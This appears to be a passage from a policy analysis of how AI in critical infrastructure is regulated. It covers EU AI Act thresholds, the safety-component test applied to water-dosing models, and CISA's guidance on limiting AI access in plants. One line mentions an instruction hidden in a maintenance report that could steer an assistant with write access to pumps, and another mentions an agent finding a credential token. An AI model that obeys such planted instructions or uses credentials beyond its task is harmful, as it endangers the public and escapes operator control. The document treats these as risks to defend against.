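The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a general-purpose model to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers can fit to civilian or military aircraft. The compute threshold is for cases where a model might be dangerous and a regulator may want to inspect it before anyone knows how it will be used.

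A dosing controller is the opposite case, because its use is known exactly and its training compute is negligible. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost every statistical model in Europe. Heim and Koessler say that compute thresholds usually make no sense for rules about particular applications, and that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. The EU covers AI in infrastructure through its separate high-risk category.

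The threshold's failure to cover the controller is therefore a flaw only if someone reads the threshold as a ranking of all AI risk. Under that reading, the controller would rank too low. In the invented example used earlier, a bad dose at one plant seriously harms 5,000 people, which is 100 times the number of casualties in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, yet SB 53 wouldn't apply to the model that set the dose. A water company also can't judge whether a dose is safe from the fact that its supplier's model is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

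The threshold is more open to criticism when applied to the general-purpose models it is meant to cover. If tens of models are above the line, it no longer helps a regulator decide which to examine first. A yes-or-no rule also can't capture differences as large as those between OpenAI's models on the hardest British test network, so regulators depend on the tests that follow. The threshold is still useful because it obliges the developer to carry out those tests.

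### Perplexity as a substitute

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

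Perplexity is a direct transformation of loss, so using it instead of compute removes one link from the chain between compute and risk. With the invented correlations above, its correlation with risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of 0.51. It would also reflect better algorithms and data, which a count of operations does not.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it practises. This can make an agent much better at its work without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its agents became more dangerous.

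Perplexity also lacks the main practical advantage of compute, because a developer can measure perplexity only on a model that already exists. A perplexity limit would have to rely on measurements during training, or on forecasts of the final score, to stop a company from passing it by accident.

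## Deployment domain as a legal trigger: the EU's critical infrastructure category

The EU AI Act has a compute threshold for general-purpose models, but its category for AI in infrastructure depends on what a system is for, regardless of training compute. Annex III lists eight areas in which particular uses of AI count as high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running essential digital services, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heat or electricity.

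An AI system is therefore not high-risk merely because it is used in the water sector. The term "safety component" is meant to distinguish a model that sets chlorine doses from one that sorts invoices, so most of the legal difficulty lies in its definition.

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The first test depends on what the provider, the company that develops or sells the system, intends it to do, and the second on the consequences of its failure or malfunction.

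Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes safety components more narrowly for infrastructure. They directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property, but the system can function without them. The recital's examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

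### Three conditions in the draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The infrastructure section lists two conditions and adds another under a later heading. The law firm McCann FitzGerald counts three conditions in total in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its operator must be a "critical entity", meaning an organisation that a national government has designated under the EU's directive on the resilience of essential services.

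Because of the last condition, the same controller can be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another. A supplier has to classify its product before selling it, but operators don't have to tell suppliers that they are critical entities. The Commission says that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without explaining why.

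The condition also depends on the operator's importance rather than on how widely the system is used. Suppose one supplier sells the same dosing system to 100 small utilities that each serve 5,000 people. If no government has designated any of these utilities as critical, a faulty update could affect half a million people even though the system was never legally classified as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation was originally due to close on 23 June, but the Commission's page for the guidelines gives 23 July. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

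The law has changed since the draft. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It specifies that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. It also adds three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which affect infrastructure. One excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation or convenience. The other makes a system a safety component anyway if its failure would endanger health and safety.

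Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* reports that negotiators had agreed the outline of the Omnibus on 7 May, and the draft guidelines already give its postponed dates. But the guidelines' infrastructure section would count a system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous situations or triggering a safe stop. The section has no separate test for systems that are dangerous when they fail.

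### Where the examples fall

The draft illustrates the category with examples, which the Commission repeats on its European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Predictor of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
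| Controller that adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes | Limits harm to people and vehicles |
| Translation tool for transport staff and drivers | Yes | Contributes to the safety of public transport |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle core safety functions |
| Warning of an impending power outage | No | One precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
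| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | Used only for cybersecurity |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to harm |

Model size doesn't determine which row a system belongs in. The third row could include a traffic-signal model with 1,001 parameters, and the fourth could include a translation tool that uses a large language model.

The reasons are harder to reconcile. The overflow predictor and the outage warning both predict trouble so that somebody can act in time, but only the first is high-risk. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because an operator decides what to do. Elsewhere in the document, it says that human involvement can't change a system's purpose and so doesn't affect whether the system falls within Annex III.

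The Commission adds that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. That is true, but the tool can also fail to warn of a real one. If operators come to rely on the warnings, a missed outage may be worse than it would have been without the tool, because fewer people are watching for the signs.

The classification of predictive maintenance is similarly confusing. One of the six safety functions is detecting a need for maintenance that could directly lead to physical harm if neglected. But both maintenance tools among the examples, one for roads and one for gas pipelines, fall outside the category because other safeguards would still work without them.

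That reasoning appears in several of the exclusions. Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This is close to the independent check that forms part of access reach, so a rule based on deployment domain also takes access into account. It makes sense to regulate a system less if something else would stop its mistakes, but the provider has to know that the backup is independent. In the 2026 attacks on American controllers, intruders disabled automatic shutdowns along with the ordinary controls.

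### The grid-imbalance forecast

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously. The imbalance forecast in the draft predicts the gap between them, for instance every 15 minutes. A person supervises it, grid staff use it for planning, and companies that trade electricity respond to it directly. The Commission acknowledges that an error could mislead all of them, affect grid stability and lead to supply failures. It nevertheless leaves the forecast out of the critical infrastructure category because the link to harm is indirect.

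An indirect link can still matter. Suppose a grid operator holds 1,000 megawatts of reserve, power it can call on at short notice, and the grid is about to be 500 megawatts short. The forecast wrongly shows a surplus, so generators cut output by 600 megawatts. The shortage grows to 1,100 megawatts, more than the reserve can cover. No single trader could have caused this, but they all made the same mistake because they used the same forecast.

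A good argument for the Commission's answer is that almost any forecast, even an ordinary weather forecast, can contribute to an accident if enough people act on it, so a category that covered all forecasts would no longer distinguish the dangerous systems. Recital 55 also refers to direct protection. In most cases the reserve and the supervisor would compensate for the error.

But directness is a poor measure of how much damage an error can do. A pressure sensor in one street has a more direct link to harm than a forecast used across a country, but its failure affects far fewer people. According to the same recital, the category is meant to address failures that could endanger people on a large scale and seriously disrupt ordinary life, as a large blackout does.

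The new failure rule might bring the forecast back into the category, depending on how courts read "would endanger". The forecast probably stays out if the phrase means that a failure would usually put people in danger, but it may be included if a realistic chance of danger is enough.

### A dosing controller under the test

The K-water system, in which models set chemical doses at 43 South Korean plants, would be a difficult case if it ran in the EU.

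A model that infers a dose from sensor readings fits the Act's definition of an AI system, but a controller that only follows an engineer's fixed rules generally would not. Drinking water is on the list, and the draft also includes wastewater treatment. A government would very likely designate an operator as large as K-water as a critical entity. Splitting the software would not avoid the category, because the European Commission would assess connected AI systems with a joint purpose as one system. The model that sorts the river water and the model that calculates the dose would therefore probably be assessed together.

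It is much less clear whether the controller is a safety component, and the answer may differ between its functions. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the entries below are predictions.

| What the model sets | Safety functions in the May draft | Failure rule in the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dose | Arguable | Almost certainly met |
| Coagulant dose | Probably not met if sold as a way to save chemicals | Probably met, since too little can let microbes through |
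| Filter timetable | Probably not met | Depends on whether later checks would catch cloudy water |
| Inlet valves | Probably not met | Depends on how much treated water is in store |

Whether a chlorine-dosing system counts as a safety component under the draft is arguable, because disinfection protects people but not the plant. A tenfold overdose could injure thousands of people without damaging the plant. Recital 55 treats protecting the infrastructure and protecting people as alternatives. The draft merges them into a single test, under which a system must prevent harm by directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity. On a strict reading, a model that protects only the people who drink the water fails this test.

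The traffic-light example, however, suggests that a dosing controller could be a safety component. Both controllers read sensors and adjust equipment, and the Commission considers the traffic-light controller a safety component because bad settings could hurt people. Limiting harm by controlling how the infrastructure behaves is also one of the six safety functions.

The draft's section on consumer and industrial products offers an even closer parallel, because there the European Commission does apply the failure test. It describes an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A coagulant model also saves money, and its failure can make people ill. It would be odd if the definition covered an AI system in one household's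 gas appliance but not one used to treat a city's water.

### Can a controller be too essential to count?

Recital 55 raises another problem because it describes safety components as things the system can function without. A fire alarm fits this description, since a data centre runs normally with a broken alarm. But a waterworks can't treat water without dosing it, so if "the system" means the treatment process, a provider could argue that a dosing controller is necessary and therefore falls outside the category.

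The AI can instead be read as an optional addition, which means it can be a safety component. The plant needs a dose, but an operator can determine it with a jar test and enter it by hand, without a model.

Under the second reading, the model becomes more likely to fall outside the category if staff lose their skill at manual dosing, because the plant can then no longer function without it. Its failure also becomes more dangerous at that point. The draft's advice about backups has the opposite effect, since a working manual fallback strengthens the plant's argument that its AI is not a safety component.

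The draft mentions that infrastructure can function without a system both when it includes a system as a safety component and when it excludes one. It describes a system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges as a safety component, and notes that managing the bridge doesn't require it. It excludes a traffic analytics platform partly because traffic systems can function without the platform.

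A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, and neither Article 3(14) nor the new failure rule requires a safety component to be unnecessary for the system to function. The failure rule is also more recent, and it applies throughout the regulation, not only to products. A chlorine controller is therefore more likely than not to be in the category. The same is probably true of a coagulant controller, though that is more open to dispute. A dosing example in the final guidelines would resolve most of the practical uncertainty.

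A general-purpose assistant can also fall into the category because of how its provider describes it. According to the draft's general principles, if a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. A utility that turns an ordinary assistant into a safety component of its plant may take on the provider's duties.

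### What the provider would have to do

Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration among the duties for high-risk systems. The Act also requires technical documentation, automatic logs, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Several of these requirements would address weaknesses in dosing models described earlier. Data governance would require the provider to check whether the training records represent the water the model will be used on, which records ending before the summer storms would not. Logs would make it possible to count bad doses and operator overrides. Human oversight means that trained staff must be able to interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. For systems that keep learning, the Act also requires measures against feedback loops, in which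 a model's past outputs distort its later inputs.

But the provider would check all this itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, as the European Union notes in the Omnibus. The Act requires a provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level but leaves the details to technical standards. It doesn't set a maximum dose or require a physical interlock, though an interlock may be the obvious way to reduce the risk.

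The rules have been delayed partly because those standards are late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament. The guidelines were also late, having been due on 2 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

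The Omnibus delayed the start of the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's text applies the December 2027 date to Annex III, and therefore to water, although Digital Policy Alert gives the 2028 date for the new safety-component paragraphs in general.

### Systems already in use

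A system in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines and some law firms' summaries give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the final Omnibus links it to the new starting date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It isn't obvious whether a waterworks company owned by a city or state counts as a public authority.

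The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the units already installed. If a supplier installs one controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This spares the supplier from certifying a product that customers already use, but it allows an unassessed design to spread to many more plants.

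The exemption is difficult to apply to water models. K-water trains its models on plant records, so the controllers at two plants may run identical software and still calculate different doses from the same readings. A lawyer could describe them as one model or as two. It is also unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. A plant has to retrain its model when the river changes, so the exemption soon ends if retraining counts, but if it doesn't, the plant could replace everything the model has learned and remain exempt. An unsure operator might delay necessary retraining.

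### The case for a narrow category

The lawmakers mainly argue that the old definition was unclear and risked covering more systems than their danger justified. The Omnibus also cites a heavier compliance burden than expected, caused by missing standards and slow preparations in member states. Similarly, the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems* describes the Commission as having resisted pressure for a broad interpretation in the draft guidelines.

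Existing law may also make some of the category's requirements redundant. EU drinking-water rules limit contaminants and require testing regardless of whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network chose the dose. A utility that already has to prove its water is safe may gain little from a second set of documents. The extra paperwork could also discourage operators from adopting tools that make infrastructure safer. For example, a grid operator might go without an outage-warning system if installing one meant months of paperwork.

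The reply is that water tests check only the result and may come after people have drunk the water. A utility can't learn from them how its model will respond to a failed sensor or an unfamiliar flood. The Omnibus describes the high-risk requirements as covering dangers particular to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, which other product law may not address.

Cost matters most for small systems. Suppose compliance costs €200,000 a year per system, however many plants use it, and halves the chance of a bad dose. As in the earlier invented example, each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a bad dose, which would seriously harm 1 percent of the people the plant serves. A large plant serves 500,000 people and a small one 5,000.

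| Who uses the system | Serious injuries avoided per year | Cost of each injury avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 43 large plants | 10.75 | about €19,000 |
| One large plant | 0.25 | €800,000 |
| 100 small plants | 0.25 | €800,000 |
| One small plant | 0.0025 | €80 million |

On these numbers, imposing the full duties on a system built for one small town would be unreasonable, which supports an exemption like the one the critical-entity condition creates. But the condition would probably also exempt a system shared by 100 small plants, where the duties would prevent as many injuries as at the large plant for the same cost. A threshold based on the total number of people who depend on one supplier's model would separate these cases better, although the supplier would have to update the count as it sold more systems.

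A definition based on intent also favors providers who word their product descriptions carefully. Two companies could sell identical dosing models, one as protection against contamination and the other as a way to cut chemical bills, and only the first would clearly have a safety function. K-water's slides make both claims, listing accident prevention among the savings. The failure rule removes most of this advantage, because describing the product differently doesn't change what a bad dose does to people. If the final guidelines kept the May draft's list of functions as the only test, the advantage would return in practice, at least until a court ruled otherwise.

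### Montana's lighter duty

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, mainly protects the private ownership and use of computing resources from state restrictions. It also requires the deployer of a critical AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

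A dosing controller fits this wording more easily than the EU's, although the phrase "critical AI system" leaves some room for argument. The test is whether the AI controls the facility, so it doesn't matter whether chlorine protects the pipes or the people, or whether the plant could run without the model. Partial control is enough, so the wording would cover a model that sets only one of several doses.

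Montana's duty is much lighter than the EU's. It falls on the deployer, who may know the plant well but have little information about how the supplier trained the model. In the EU the provider has to meet the requirements before it sells the system, while in Montana the deployer writes its policy after the system is running. A small utility could manage that, but its model might set doses for the first weeks or months with no policy in place.

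## Limiting access: the 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

Much of CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is about what an AI system in a plant can access and who can stop it, whereas the EU's two tests are based on how much computation was used to train a model and what its provider intends it to do. CISA wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre, the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and they published it on 3 December 2025.

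The guidance covers machine-learning models of any size, including large language models and agents. It places predictive models mostly at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, but this describes common practice and isn't a rule. Most of its examples at the lower levels only monitor, warn or recommend, whereas K-water's dosing models have more direct control.

### Five ways to limit access

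If an AI system on the office network logs in to the plant to get readings, an intruder who takes over the AI system may be able to log in too. The agencies therefore prefer a push-based design, in which the plant sends out the data the AI needs without accepting a standing connection. They suggest one-way transfers through a holding area that records what passes through it.

A human in the loop can stop bad outputs before they act on equipment. The agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without such a person, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. But K-water's models make new predictions every one to five minutes, so a person approving every coagulant dose would make 288 to 1,440 decisions a day. For AI that updates the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This would be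 more practical for a dosing model, since staff would only have to judge the unusual doses.

A plant also needs a way to keep running when the AI fails or drifts. The agencies recommend failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual operation at preset thresholds. At a waterworks, conventional automation could be a formula that sets the chemical dose in proportion to the flow, though this would use more chemicals than a good AI model.

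Operators should also be able to switch AI features off. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. If a supplier's update makes such a feature unreliable, a utility that cannot turn it off must accept the fault or remove the device. The agencies advise buyers to specify in their contracts the conditions for disabling AI features and to keep control over turning them off.

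Vendor disclosure addresses access that the operator doesn't know about. Suppliers should list the AI in their products, explain where the models run and warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Many operators lack this information. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, 26 percent of working AI deployments in industrial plants could write data or commands back to the control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26 percent (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). These deployments typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the three companies documents whether the combination can send commands.

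Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9 percent of survey respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. A utility needs this mapping to limit AI's access. Nozomi sells industrial security and co-sponsored the survey, but the finding agrees with SANS's.

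### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models can hallucinate, producing false but plausible statements. CyberScoop gives the example of a generative model at a water plant that misreads odd sensor values and makes a recommendation that changes the chemical dose. The water is then treated incorrectly even though nobody has broken in and every security control works.

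Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. This makes rare errors hard to find by testing. If a model answers a particular question wrongly once in 1,000 times, 100 trials would miss the error about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A plant that asked the question every hour would get about nine wrong answers a year. A decision tree may also be wrong, but it repeats its errors when given the same readings, so an engineer who finds one can reproduce it.

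"Safety" in the guidance always means physical safety, so the warning doesn't rule out language models that summarise maintenance logs or suggest ways to save electricity. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a pump schedule chosen to save money could leave the water tower low during a fire.

### An assistant that schedules pumps

A hypothetical town uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour, day and night. Its tower holds 2,000 cubic metres, and its pumps deliver 250 cubic metres an hour. Electricity is cheap from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The utility asks a general-purpose assistant to plan when the pumps should run.

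| The assistant's access | New harm | What contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Exported data only | An operator enters a bad schedule, or the exported records leak | The operator's check, a fixed rule that starts the pumps when the tower is low, limits on what the plant exports |
| Live read access | An intruder who takes over the assistant has a route into the plant network | Pushing out a fresh copy of the data instead |
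| Write access | A bad schedule takes effect before anyone reads it | Limits on commands, human approval, a low-level rule the assistant can't change, an off switch |

If the assistant receives only exported data, the plant sends the tower level and pump records to an office server every hour, and an operator reads the assistant's schedule before entering it. Suppose the assistant proposes pumping only at the cheap overnight rate. The tower holds 1,800 cubic metres at 6 a.m. and 200 by 10 p.m. Overnight it gains only 1,200, because the town keeps using water, so it starts the second day at 1,400 and runs dry at 8 p.m. The correct schedule includes another 1.6 hours of pumping each day at the expensive rate.

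An operator could easily miss this mistake because the schedule works on the first day. A fixed rule that starts the pumps whenever the tower falls below 500 cubic metres would catch it at 7 p.m. that day, and the only cost would be some expensive electricity.

Exported records can also help an attacker. The agencies warn that a central store of operational data can help someone plan a more targeted attack, and they advise against sharing sensitive data with models that outside companies host. The assistant can work from the tower level without access to the network diagram.

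Live read access would give the assistant fresher data, but this hardly matters for pump scheduling. The tower's level changes by at most 150 cubic metres an hour, so an hourly export is never wrong by more than 7.5 percent of the tower's capacity. An export every five minutes would reduce this to 0.6 percent. Pushing the data out more often is a better choice here than live access, which would require a standing connection into the utility's plant. An assistant that can read configuration files might also find a password in them, as the agent at PocketOS found a token.

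With write access, the assistant starts and stops the pumps itself. The faulty schedule takes effect without anyone reading it, as does one produced by an instruction hidden in a maintenance report. The assistant might also switch the pumps on and off every few minutes, which can overheat the motors and send pressure surges through the mains.

Michael Hoffman, who wrote SANS's report on the survey, recommends checks between the AI and the controller. According to Help Net Security, the checks should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change and flag anything unusual. A person should also sign off on safety-related changes. For the pumps, the utility could add a minimum time between starts. But these checks would pass the faulty schedule, because each command is ordinary and only their total is wrong. The low-level rule catches the error because it responds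 to the amount of water in the tower.

That rule protects the town only if the assistant can't change the 500 cubic metre threshold, so a float switch wired to the pumps would be safer than a setting in software.

The agencies also advise operators, before adopting AI, to ask whether an established technology would do the job. NSA (2025) summarises the advice as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. In this town, a timer set to run the pumps overnight and for 1.6 hours in the afternoon would save as much as the assistant. The assistant is more useful when demand and prices vary from day to day.

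### Language models in control software

The separation between small models near the machinery and large ones in the office is already weakening. Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions makes GENESIS, software for building SCADA systems and operators' screens. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that the company is adding an assistant that draws new screen symbols on request. Its product marketing manager, Roy Kok, also expects assistants to build whole applications from written instructions. He says two forms of AI will run on site: a self-contained large language model and more specialised functions similar to machine learning. The company is prototyping the specialised functions to detect faults.

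A single SCADA product may therefore soon contain both an embedded model and a general-purpose language model. Kok cautions that many AI demonstrations in this field aren't practical, and the assistant is for engineers who design screens, not operators on shift. But the symbols it draws include alarm levels and actions as well as pictures. A symbol with the wrong alarm level could hide a nearly empty tower from operators, even if the assistant never had access to a pump. An engineer should test each generated symbol before it goes live, for example by feeding it a false low reading.

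Running a language model on site helps security because the plant doesn't need a cloud connection. Small models have always had this advantage. For example, a decision tree that sets a dose can run on a computer beside the pump. Model size therefore affects access indirectly. Most of the deployments in the SANS survey that could write to control systems did so through the cloud.

Agents remain rare in this field. In the Nozomi survey, 5 percent of respondents had an agent in production for industrial cybersecurity, and 16.2 percent were running a pilot or proof of concept. These figures cover security work such as sorting alerts. The share of respondents who let agents run the industrial process may be lower.

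### When advice becomes control

An assistant that only gives advice depends on a person to reject bad advice, and people check less carefully after months of good advice. For the pump schedule,

bad schedules entered per year = bad schedules written × share that the operator misses.

If 1 in 100 of the assistant's daily schedules is bad, it writes 3.65 bad schedules a year. An operator who catches 90 percent of them enters about one bad schedule every three years. If the operator comes to trust the assistant and catches only 20 percent, the operator enters almost three a year, eight times as many. An audit of the assistant's access would not reveal this increase, because its permissions haven't changed.

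Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, also warns in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* of AI recommendations that override manual checks. The agencies likewise warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment without it. They recommend training staff to check outputs by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. A utility could also measure how well its operators check the AI's outputs by occasionally giving them a deliberately bad schedule in a drill.

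False alarms also make operators less attentive. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour, raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks and catches 90 percent of real faults, which occur once a month. It would produce about seven false alarms and 0.9 real ones a month, so about one alarm in nine would be real. An operator who dismissed every alarm would usually be right. The agencies therefore ask operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real faults occur.

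Some failures also happen too fast for a person to stop. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A person can reasonably check a pump schedule, because a bad one takes hours to empty a tower, but a command that can damage a motor in seconds needs an interlock.

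### Staffing and the 48-hour question

Keeping one person at the screen day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Many small utilities can't afford that, yet a staff shortage is also a common reason to adopt AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that a third of organisations in another SANS survey, from 2026, were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies. In the same survey, 68 percent said losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their security work and incident response. A utility that buys AI because it has too few operators may also have too few people to supervise the AI.

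Manual operation, which helped towns in Minnesota through the July 2026 attacks, also depends on staff. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports what 696 practitioners told SANS about running their critical processes by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Could sustain safe production | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

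The 15 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 85 percent would fail, because almost half of those didn't know. The respondents also worked in many industries, so the figure for water utilities could be different. The question was about losing all central control, which is much worse than losing an AI model. A plant whose dosing model fails can usually return to fixed rules and keep its SCADA screens. The survey is therefore better evidence about a cyberattack than about a faulty model, unless the fault or an intruder also disables the conventional automation.

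Security leaders were far more confident. All who answered expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its office IT, 62 percent of them by temporarily using manual controls. The comparison is rough because the sample was smaller and the question slightly different. The leaders also said that only 58 percent of their exercises required plant managers or frontline staff to take part. A utility that counts on manual fallback should rehearse it with the people who would carry it out.

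### Whether existing standards are enough

Some industrial engineers think AI needs few new rules. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that a plant following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial security "should have little risk from embedded AI". Under these standards, a plant groups its equipment into zones and allows only listed kinds of communication between them, through channels called conduits. The network blocks any connection from the AI to the internet that nobody has listed.

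This works well against hidden cloud connections, and it would also keep the pump assistant out of the plant unless somebody deliberately let it in. It protects much less against bad outputs. A dosing model has to communicate with the dosing controller, so the plant will list that connection. A dose ten times too high can then pass through as easily as a correct one, because a firewall that allows an authorised connection doesn't check whether the requested change is safe. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* describes the same weakness in engineering workstations, which must be able to reprogram controllers.

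The nine agencies partly agree with Reynolds, since they advise operators to integrate AI as they would any new industrial system. But they add that AI may not meet the safety standards industrial plants require, and that current technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT. A plant that follows 62443 still needs limits on the doses themselves and someone to watch for drift.

In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced a revision of the institute's general guide to OT security, to incorporate lessons learned and align it with other NIST guidance. The draft was published on 21 September, and comments closed on 30 November. The notice announcing the draft, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists a new section on water systems and architecture advice based on zero trust, the principle that a network should verify every request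 instead of trusting whatever is already inside. AI isn't among the listed updates, though the list covers only the main changes. Zero trust could restrict an assistant's account to reading a single value but, like zones and conduits, it doesn't check whether an authorised dose is correct.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

The agencies' guidance is voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury calls it a useful high-level roadmap but says it leaves practical questions open, including how to evaluate vendors and who is liable when something goes wrong. Small utilities probably have little power to negotiate the contract terms the agencies recommend, so ready-made designs may help them more. NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, has built and demonstrated secure remote-access systems for water utilities of different sizes, using products already on the market.

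Old equipment is another obstacle. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who says that some industrial systems can't be replaced easily or even isolated from the rest of the network without serious problems. He was criticising a different report, but his objection applies to any advice that relies on separating networks. The objection matters less for new AI, because a utility that can't isolate an old controller can still decide not to connect an assistant to it.

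There is some evidence that binding rules reduce harm. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that, in SANS's 2025 survey, sites under mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. This comparison rests on few incidents. Of 330 respondents, 22 percent had an incident, and 8 percent of those incidents, or about six, posed a risk to physical safety or reliability. Regulated sites may also differ in other ways, such as having larger security budgets.

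Rules don't guarantee compliance either. The US government required its civilian agencies to list their networked industrial and smart devices by September 2024. Two years later, only seven of the 22 agencies that auditors reviewed had fully met the requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. An industry coalition wants CISA to issue a binding directive on OT security, but the directive would apply only to federal agencies, not to the private companies and local governments that run most American water systems.
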